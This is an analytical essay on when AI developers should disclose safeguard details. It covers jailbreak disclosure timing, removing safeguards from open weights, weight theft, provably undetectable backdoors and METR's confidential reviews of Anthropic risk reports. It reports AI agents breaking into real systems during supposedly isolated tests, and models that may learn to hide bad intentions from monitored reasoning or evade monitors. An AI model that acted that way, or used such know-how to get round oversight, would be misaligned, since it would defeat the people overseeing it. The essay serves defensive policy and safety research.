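Publishing a flaw is better than staying silent if the repair takes less than ten days. Reporting it privately is better still, unless the provider ignores the report. With these numbers, publishing immediately is better than reporting privately only if public pressure makes the provider more than six times as fast. Anderson's nine-month wait for one vendor shows that this can happen.

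The case for secrecy is strongest when a flaw cannot be fixed. Swire considered defenders who have fixed everything they can but still have a flaw. Disclosing that flaw attracts more attackers without helping the defenders fix it. A provider that believes it cannot prevent every universal jailbreak may be in this position with some of them, although outsiders might have better ideas.

### What a provider can safely publish

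Supporters of disclosure do not recommend disclosing everything, as David Byrden noted in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* (Byrden, 2004). He objected that the debate often treats disclosure as all or nothing. For an AI safeguard, the balance between the benefits and risks of disclosure varies a good deal with the kind of information.

| Information | Help to attackers | Help to others |
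|---|---|---|
| The safeguard exists | Usually very little | Users can understand and contest refusals |
| Its general method | Little, if the method is already well known | Other developers can copy it and researchers can criticize it |
| Its overall failure rate | Little | Customers and governments can compare systems |
| Its exact rules, thresholds and working failures | Often a great deal | Mostly useful to the provider and to people testing the safeguard |

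Attackers learn that a visible safeguard exists as soon as it blocks them, so the provider loses little by announcing it, and the announcement may discourage some attackers. Disclosing silent monitoring can help attackers more, because they may not otherwise suspect it. But a provider can tell users that it monitors accounts without revealing which patterns trigger an alert, and users have a strong interest in knowing that someone may read their conversations.

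Much of the general method is already public. The Frontier Model Forum has described how its members use prompted classifiers, specially trained classifiers and probes, along with some of their weaknesses. For example, an attacker can get around a prompted classifier by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it across several accounts. A company that confirms it uses such a classifier therefore gives attackers little new information. Anthropic's first prototype classifier, though too strict to release, also resisted attacks by people who knew its architecture.

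Publishing methods particularly helps developers who have few safeguards of their own. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who build products on open models often have to combine safety tools that do not work well together. It also quotes the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which described a general consensus among security experts that open security tools help defenders more than they help attackers.

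A working detector is more useful to an attacker than a description of one, because the attacker can test requests on a private copy as often as they like without losing an account. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that researchers built to write and detect fake news. When the researchers used the detector to remove the articles it could recognize, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the researchers trained the detector on many such articles. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way before publishing them.

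An overall failure rate gives an attacker no method. It might help someone choose the weakest product, but that is often easy to discover, as FAR.AI showed with random searches that needed few resources. A detailed breakdown is riskier. If a classifier misses 1 percent of attacks in each of nine languages and 11 percent in a tenth, its average failure rate is 2 percent. An attacker who sees the full table can choose the tenth language and succeed at 5.5 times the average rate. A provider could publish the average immediately and the breakdown after fixing the weak language.

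The details in the last row of the table differ widely in how much they would help an attacker. An attacker can learn almost nothing from a threshold without the scores, and the public can learn little from it either, because the scale is arbitrary. Live scores would help an attacker much more. An attacker who saw a request's score fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would know that the last rewording had helped, even if the classifier still blocked the request. Exact rules would narrow the search for a wording that gets through, and an attacker with a working jailbreak wouldn't need to search.

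Honest users also need to know some of the rules, because programmers and biologists cannot plan their work if they have no idea what a classifier will block. Anthropic's published lists of permitted and restricted cybersecurity activities are a reasonable compromise because they show users where the boundary should be without revealing where the classifier makes mistakes.

### When a published number becomes a target

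Publishing a failure rate has another risk. Hall and colleagues point out that disclosing the metrics an AI system uses can make them easier to game. They cite Goodhart's law, an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They know of no good equivalent of this problem in computer security, where publishing a cipher does not make it worse at encrypting messages.

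A company can game a published failure rate without improving its safeguard. If 10 of 100 difficult attacks succeed, the failure rate is 10 percent. If the company adds 900 crude attacks to the test and blocks them all, the rate falls to 1 percent, although the difficult attacks work as well as before. The company can also lower the rate by blocking more requests, including harmless ones, which is partly how Anthropic's first prototype resisted attack.

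Hiding the number would prevent this kind of gaming but also remove much of the pressure to improve. A better remedy is to publish the failure rate together with the false positive rate, the kinds of attack tested and the name of whoever chose them. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, beginning with chemistry and biology. It was developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers model capabilities rather than safeguard failure rates, but it suggests that careful reporting is practical even in these sensitive fields.

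### The comparison with biosecurity

People who work on biosecurity are usually more cautious about publishing than people who work on computer security. Decades of research have not produced a vaccine for HIV, so publishing a way to make a virus that is as hard to vaccinate against would help attackers much more than doctors. Hall and colleagues report Sam Marks's suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security, because flaws in AI are also hard to fix. They add that this comparison would make AI safety more of a government responsibility.

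A jailbreak resembles a software flaw in that the provider can fix it by retraining a classifier, so it may work for only a few days. But the answer it produces may resemble a recipe for a pathogen, because the provider cannot take back instructions for a weapon once someone has them. A short-lived flaw in a biology safeguard can therefore justify more secrecy than a similar flaw in a filter for offensive jokes.

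The industry has already adopted a version of biosecurity's caution. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, published in March 2025, sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers. Under this scheme, companies should generally publish their research questions, broad methods, main findings and each study's limitations. They should share full threat models and detailed methods only with trusted groups, such as government agencies and other developers. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets should stay with the people responsible for managing the risk.

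These tiers apply to tests of models, but they would suit safeguards fairly well. The brief allows wider release of a vulnerability after a repair or after a fixed period, such as 12 months. A fixed period gives the company a reason to make the repair, which a promise to publish only after the repair does not. But if the flaw still works when the period ends, many more attackers could use it.

### Why companies withhold details

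The Frontier Model Forum gives two main reasons for caution. The first is that details may directly help someone cause harm, which it calls an information hazard. Its advice on sharing threat models recommends enough detail to support defenses "without creating roadmaps for malicious actors". The second is an attention hazard, in which even a harmless description gives people the idea of misusing AI. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* explains that experts review its biology publications for both hazards before release.

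The Frontier Model Forum offers its members a private alternative to publication. Its *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement, signed in March 2025, under which member companies share jailbreaks and other flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum also hopes to share materials too sensitive for the public, according to its *Progress Update*. This is close to what Swire called information sharing. But when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reviewed the agreement in November 2025, it was unclear how companies had implemented it or how much they used it. Outsiders have therefore had little evidence of whether private sharing is a good substitute for publication.

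Companies also have commercial reasons to keep these secrets. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarizes a later article in which Swire separated the "security motive" for secrecy from the "competitive motive". These motives are largely independent, so a company may want to hide something that would be safe to publish. In his 2001 draft, Swire argued that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society, as do government agencies, which face no competition.

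Both motives can apply to the same document, as they did to the omissions from Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report. Hall and colleagues note that software companies long cited trade secrets and innovation to argue against openness, and that greater transparency in computer security does not appear to have crippled the industry.

The same secrecy can benefit a company's reputation. The Forum's brief advises against drawing undue attention to models that are especially good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. This could keep attackers away from the weakest models, but it could also spare their developers some embarrassment. The brief is not entirely consistent. It recommends naming a tested model that is already available to the public, partly so that outside experts can help, but advises against publishing which model has a vulnerability that could significantly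 increase biological risk.

An outsider can learn something about a company's motives from what it withholds. Exact rules are valuable to both attackers and competitors, so a company might keep them secret for security or for commercial advantage. An overall failure rate is of little use to an attacker but can embarrass the company, so the security argument for hiding it is weak. But a security argument can be sound even when the company also has selfish reasons for secrecy. For example, publishing a working jailbreak for a biology safeguard would be dangerous regardless of the company's motives.

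### Evidence that publication has aided misuse

The best measurements of how disclosure affects attacks come from ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws disclosed in full to the public with attacks on flaws disclosed through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it increased the risk of a first attack after someone reported the flaw. This supports the common practice of telling the vendor first.

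Such data used to be scarce. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* identified one major exception, a study by Browne and colleagues, who found that the total number of exploits grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. If that pattern holds, half of the first year's exploits occur in the first three months, because √(1/4) = 1/2. A repair after six months comes too late for about 71 percent of that year's exploits.

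These results concern specific flaws that attackers could use, so they are most relevant to working jailbreaks. FAR.AI's tests also suggest that publication can help attackers, since attacks adapted mostly from public sources still worked against Grok and Gemini. But the attackers were researchers, so the tests do not show how much real misuse the publications caused.

None of this measures what happens when a company publishes a general description of a safeguard. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is theoretical, and they call their analysis of AI preliminary. A provider could collect better evidence by publishing a description without changing the safeguard, then using its own records to compare the number and success of attacks in the weeks before and after. The comparison would be imperfect, because publicity attracts curious people as well as criminals, and the records would omit attacks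 the provider failed to detect. It could still show whether attackers had begun to use methods the description made easier to find.

### Descriptions that later models may read

A newer argument for secrecy is that AI systems themselves could exploit published details about safeguards. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, which may include articles about how companies test and monitor models. A future model might learn from this text how a particular monitor works and, if it also had a goal that its developer did not intend, could use that information to avoid detection.

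Shevlane and Dafoe made a similar point about human attackers, who can use knowledge of a detection system to evade it. The Forum's report on safeguards mentions that Google has developed a way to assess whether models have the stealth and situational awareness needed to evade monitoring. A model with these abilities could make more use of a monitor's exact rules than of knowing that monitors exist, so the argument most strongly supports withholding the details that would also help human attackers most.

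A developer can try to remove these descriptions from its training data, but a model that can search the web might find them anyway. It might also work out the general idea from other material. The Forum warns that models can combine harmless pieces of information into knowledge that a filter was meant to exclude. Since secrecy would at best delay this, a developer that worries about a model reading its safeguards should also test whether they work when the model has the description.

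## Public and stolen model weights

Kerckhoffs's principle can apply to closed models because a developer can publish the design of a safeguard without publishing the weights it protects. Kerckhoffs himself wanted the army to use a public encryption method without publishing its dispatches. A common objection is that a cipher's owner can publish the design and still keep the key, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights has nothing left to keep secret. This is largely right about open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter.

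### What someone with the weights can do

Someone with the weights can try any number of jailbreaks on their own computers, without paying a provider for queries or risking an account ban. They can read the model's activations to calculate which changes to an input would help, or to find and remove the internal pattern associated with refusal. They can also retrain the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The provider's classifiers and account monitoring are separate programs that don't come with the weights.

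A developer can publish filters alongside an open model, but users can trivially switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They report that people have already retrained thousands of open text models to disable the safeguards. Anyone can download these retrained models, so most attackers never need to retrain one themselves.

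Developers also cannot recall open weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model downloaded more than three million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Unfixable flaws favor secrecy, and a flaw in open weights is an extreme case, but the developer has already given attackers everything they need to find it.

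Training a model to refuse gives little protection once attackers have its weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models in nine ways, mostly by retraining them, and tried up to 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a general knowledge test, because a damaged model might agree to help without being able to. At least one attack produced a score above 0.74 on every model, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against such attacks.

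Open weights make some things easier to verify. An evaluator can keep a copy of the exact model that people download, so a provider cannot quietly change it after the test. François and colleagues add that developers who build on open models control their own safety tools and avoid unexpected model updates. But the evaluator also has to consider how people could modify the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing a range of possible modified versions before release, with full access to the weights and internal states.

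### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Retraining can quickly undo a refusal because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. Before training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on about 550 billion tokens of text, they used a program to search every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the main training set.

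O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about fairly harmless subjects close to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered model, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights). According to Casper and colleagues, even the best defenses added after the main training last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them.

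That was a large improvement, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 percent of the original training text, and O'Brien and colleagues themselves called it "not a very large amount". *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such retraining run would cost about $50 in computing time.

O'Brien and colleagues expected obtaining the text to be a bigger obstacle than the computing. The team that created the dataset they used and its accompanying tests reported spending more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble because few people have the necessary expertise. However, the first attacker bears most of this expense, because once somebody publishes the dataset or the retrained model, everyone else can copy it for almost nothing.

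Protein language models learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text, and their developers usually publish the weights. Some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data to make the models less useful for designing pathogens. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes with and without these proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and hardly affected other tasks. But retraining on the missing sequences, which are easy to get from public databases, restored the lost performance. The most expensive retraining, for a model with three billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79 in computing time.

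### Whether better training can raise the cost

Newer methods try to make retraining harder. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual medical words and passages from the training data instead of whole documents. For their largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the medical knowledge as after a standard "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after training.

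In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. They then used some of those documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, adding one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Model size (parameters) | Documents filtered | Words and passages filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression during training |
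|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With suppression, an attack on the largest model needed about 20 times as many tokens, and the advantage of suppression grew with model size. But that attack needed only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 percent of the number used in the model's original training, and every defense in the table failed against the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi tried.

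The figures look far worse than those from *Deep Ignorance*, where models resisted training on hundreds of millions of tokens, but the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while *Deep Ignorance* tested models with factual questions. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of a subject long before it learns the facts. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also much larger.

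It is also unclear what happens with the largest models. Rathi and Radford found that bigger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, but Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for one of their measures. None of these experiments involved a model near the frontier.

### What filtering leaves open

A model doesn't need to remember a fact that the user can supply. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when given a paper abstract containing the answer. An added defense called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. But no combination of defenses held up when the model was both retrained and given the text. The model may help little if an attacker already has a document with the answer, but it could help more by combining information from many documents.

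Filtering has also worked much less well against harmful tendencies than against specialized knowledge. Models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make toxic, probably because insulting people doesn't require specialized knowledge. Filtering is also difficult in computer security because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can separate what attackers need from what defenders need.

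Developers of open models seldom publish evidence on whether their safeguards can be removed. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it adversarially before release. In that case, the filtering OpenAI tried was ineffective. Outsiders have to assume that a moderately skilled attacker can remove any safeguards on most other open models.

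### Are secret weights a key?

Nobody could guess a company's secret weights, because they consist of billions of numbers or more, but in other respects they make a poor cryptographic key. Replacing them means training another model, which is slow and very expensive, and a thief's copy of the old weights would still work. By contrast, once an army changes a stolen cipher key, the thief cannot use the old one to read new messages.

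One theft can also expose several systems. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, so anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model, without the classifiers or the checks on customers. The thief could then retrain the model to remove its remaining refusals. The thief could also develop jailbreaks on the stolen copy in private and use them against the hosted service.

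Ordinary use can also reveal something about the weights. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. The copy may be worse than the original, but this is still a weakness that a well-designed cipher does not have, because using the cipher does not gradually reveal its key.

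The weights are more like the message that a cipher protects than its key. The keys are the passwords and encryption keys that control access to the weights, and the company can replace those if they leak. Kerckhoffs's principle applies well here. A company could publish the general design of its security and still keep the weights and keys secret, as long as the security did not depend on thieves not knowing the design.

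One advantage weights have over a short key is that their size makes them slower to steal. A thief can memorize a password or send it in a single message. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. If the data center limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying the model out would take more than 11 days, which would give the company time to notice.

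Weights are also easier to guard than the ideas behind them. According to a follow-up report from RAND, an American research organization, a company can keep weights in a few secure places, while knowledge of how to train a good model is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Kerckhoffs distrusted secrets that too many people held, and weights are a fairly good secret by that standard.

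### Which thieves a company can stop

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels in RAND's main report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), according to the attackers a company could resist. A summary with the same title from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the lowest level, SL1, as protection against amateurs. SL3 covers more advanced criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 covers a nation state that has made the company a top target. Each level is in effect a short threat model, so a company that names its level tells outsiders which attackers it does not expect to stop.

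Anthropic has been fairly open about this limit. Its 2025 policy required its more capable models to be "highly protected" against thieves who did not work for a government. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, and *responsible scaling policy v3*, a summary of the announcement, cites RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies.

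Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the company's own security must now protect against insiders, while its recommendations for the industry call for SL4 and for protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's reasoning that it might fall behind less careful rivals if it alone accepted the most demanding requirements. Mowshowitz replied that a company should at least try hard to meet the standard it recommends for everyone. Both points are reasonable, but weak security makes theft easier whatever the reason for it.

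Outsiders have little evidence about how well such protections work. The first risk report that Anthropic published under the new policy includes a short appendix on weight security, with a list of notable controls, right after an appendix that the company redacted entirely. A lack of reported thefts is not very reassuring either. As SecurityWeek noted in its coverage of RAND's report, a skilled thief can copy weights and leave the originals untouched, so the owner may never know. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone stole a model's weights last year, and a 70 percent chance that any theft would go unnoticed or unannounced. After a year without news, the probability of a theft is still

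(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7 percent.

Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, keeping one company's weights perfectly secret would still delay public access to similar abilities by only about that long. The delay is worth having if defenders use it, for example to fix software flaws that the closed model has found.

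### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Even published weights may not give outsiders enough evidence to judge a system's safety, as a result from cryptography shows. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly adds a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's decision by slightly altering the input. It can then charge applicants for advice on which digits of the loan amount to change.

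Their first method works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks for a valid signature hidden in minor details of the application. If there is one, it gives the answer the applicant paid for. Otherwise it behaves like the original. Unless the bank could forge a signature, it could test the classifier indefinitely without finding an input that triggers the altered behavior. But someone who examined the classifier's internals might notice the part that checks signatures.

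The second method hides the backdoor even from someone with the complete model and its training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. For any test D that runs in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that

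|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]| is negligible,

where D outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any power of the security parameter, which measures how hard the underlying problem is.

The proof assumes that certain problems are too hard for computers to solve. For a type of model called random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which means detecting a faint wave-like pattern along one secret direction in noisy data. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) that cryptographers also use to design encryption. For simple neural networks with one hidden layer, the problem is sparse PCA, which means finding a hidden pattern that affects only a few of many variables. If someone found a fast way to solve these problems, the guarantee would no longer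 hold.

The attacker in this scheme follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Even if the bank knows the method, the training data and every weight, the backdoor stays hidden because the bank lacks the key.

### How far the result reaches

The models in the 2022 proof are much simpler than a modern chatbot. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof covers only networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models with a technique that scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can work out what it does, but the technique is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes newer backdoors for more realistic networks. These backdoors escaped the detection methods that researchers tried, which is much weaker evidence than a proof.

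Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) went further with a proof for deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their backdoor lets its owner find two quite different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. They also describe a weakness in the 2022 work, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. In the random Fourier features version, someone without the key could fool the model more effectively than the backdoor's owner could.

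The new proof requires the network's first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, and the later layers not to stretch or shrink differences too much. Chatbots do not normally have such a first layer. The guarantee holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power, but that detector could still have an advantage of roughly √(m/n). If the layer compresses its input 100 to 1, that is about 10 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

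*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that one common kind of backdoor cannot have this protection. In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that teach the model to respond to a trigger. Kaneko argues that if the model could learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of labeled examples could learn it by running the same training. If the rule were too hard to learn, the attacker could not have taught it to the model. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters fit this prediction.

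The argument helps a defender who has examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an incident. An auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has no such examples. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions.

It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. Each of the three steps has about a 15 percent chance of error, so the calculation fails at most about 45 percent of the time. Repeating it with different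 values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if an attacker chose x and y.

This works because addition has a simple structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain other regular patterns. Nobody has shown that judging whether a request is harmful has this kind of structure.

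A customer could also prevent the tampering by supplying the random numbers for training, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested as a way to block their second method. The trainer would have to prove that it had used those numbers and followed the agreed procedure. In 2022, producing such a proof took considerably more computing than the training itself.

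## Confidential review and proof without publication

A company that won't publish the details of a safeguard can show them to a few outsiders under a confidentiality agreement. It can also use cryptography or special hardware to prove particular facts about the safeguard to everyone. Leading AI companies already use confidential review, and laws in California and the European Union set some limits on what those companies may withhold. Technical proofs are less established and much better at showing that a safeguard is running than that it works.

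### METR's first look behind the redactions

The best-documented reviews come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's intentions was very low but not negligible. This is a different danger from jailbreaks, but Anthropic let METR see some of the evidence it withheld from the public, so the case shows what the public gains when an outside reviewer reads unpublished evidence.

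According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the risk report with and without redactions, an internal team's critique, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. METR also listed assumptions that its conclusions would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. Several concerned the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out instead of giving them up.

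Anthropic first said it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Readers of the public version could hardly have caught this mistake, since Anthropic had apparently missed it too.

METR was less able to check facts that only Anthropic could supply. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it finished. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

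Anthropic chose which passages to redact and asked METR to judge how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had struck a reasonable balance with the public interest, and whether any redacted passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. The passages dealt with training methods, the filtering of training data, differences between models and internal research. METR thought the redactions were small and justified on balance, and it confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred. Only the comparisons of successive models mattered to METR's assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public version what kind of information it had shared about them.

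### How the terms changed in 2026

METR has since carried out several more reviews, with varying access and under varying terms.

| Published | Company and subject | What METR saw | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to questions | Review before publication | Nothing |
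| March 2026 | Anthropic, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to questions | Redaction and veto | Detail in one minor point |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, automated research | Supplementary evidence, answers to questions | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files | Redaction | Some figures and quoted reasoning |
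| October 2026 | Anthropic, misaligned behavior | Internal report only | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, speed of AI research | Extensive internal data | Redaction | Most of the most informative evidence |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examines five redactions. METR thought publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not improve the public's understanding much, although the company could have released some information from one of them with little downside. Anthropic had attributed one redaction to public safety, and METR thought the reason should read "public safety and operational security". Readers who haven't seen a redacted passage can't tell whether the stated reason for removing it is complete.

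Anthropic's private answers did not always strengthen its case. The company told METR that one experiment had methodological problems. The experiment measured how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and the company said the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

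Anthropic revised its report after reading the first draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions of the report and recommended the earlier review to readers (METR, 2026). This is a good practice because a reader who saw only the final review would not know how much the company had fixed under pressure.

The May review is the clearest case of published disagreement. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) revealed that the lowest answer to the survey's most important question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.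 Five people had at first given higher answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them individually. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of such automation.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review but didn't. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if nothing had appeared.

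In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six people received this access, along with company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. Anthropic may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose when Anthropic does so and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material.

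The resulting review was better informed but harder for the public to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the confidential details might help its competitors progress faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers who cannot see it have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

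### When a confidential review is worth trusting

Access matters most, because a reviewer who sees only a company's argument can check its logic but not its facts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. METR had extensive internal data when it reviewed another section of the same report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

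The prospect of outside access can also make a company search its own records more carefully. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found a fourth incident while assembling material for METR, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

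Reviewers still learn much less from reading about a monitoring system than from attacking it. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and another worked with the AI safety group Redwood Research on a similar exercise at OpenAI that autumn. METR reported that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These exercises are the part of METR's confidential work most similar to the informed testing of safeguards by UK AISI and CAISI.

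Independence is hard to judge from payments alone. METR took no fee for its August investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also depends on companies inviting it back. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

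Anthropic also chose METR as its reviewer. Another body could make that choice instead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, may request an external review of its risk reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report and urged it to do so at least next time.

A company's control over the wording matters too. For a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit METR's draft, and METR (2026) then approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, so readers know the wording was agreed, but they can't tell which phrases METR would have chosen alone.

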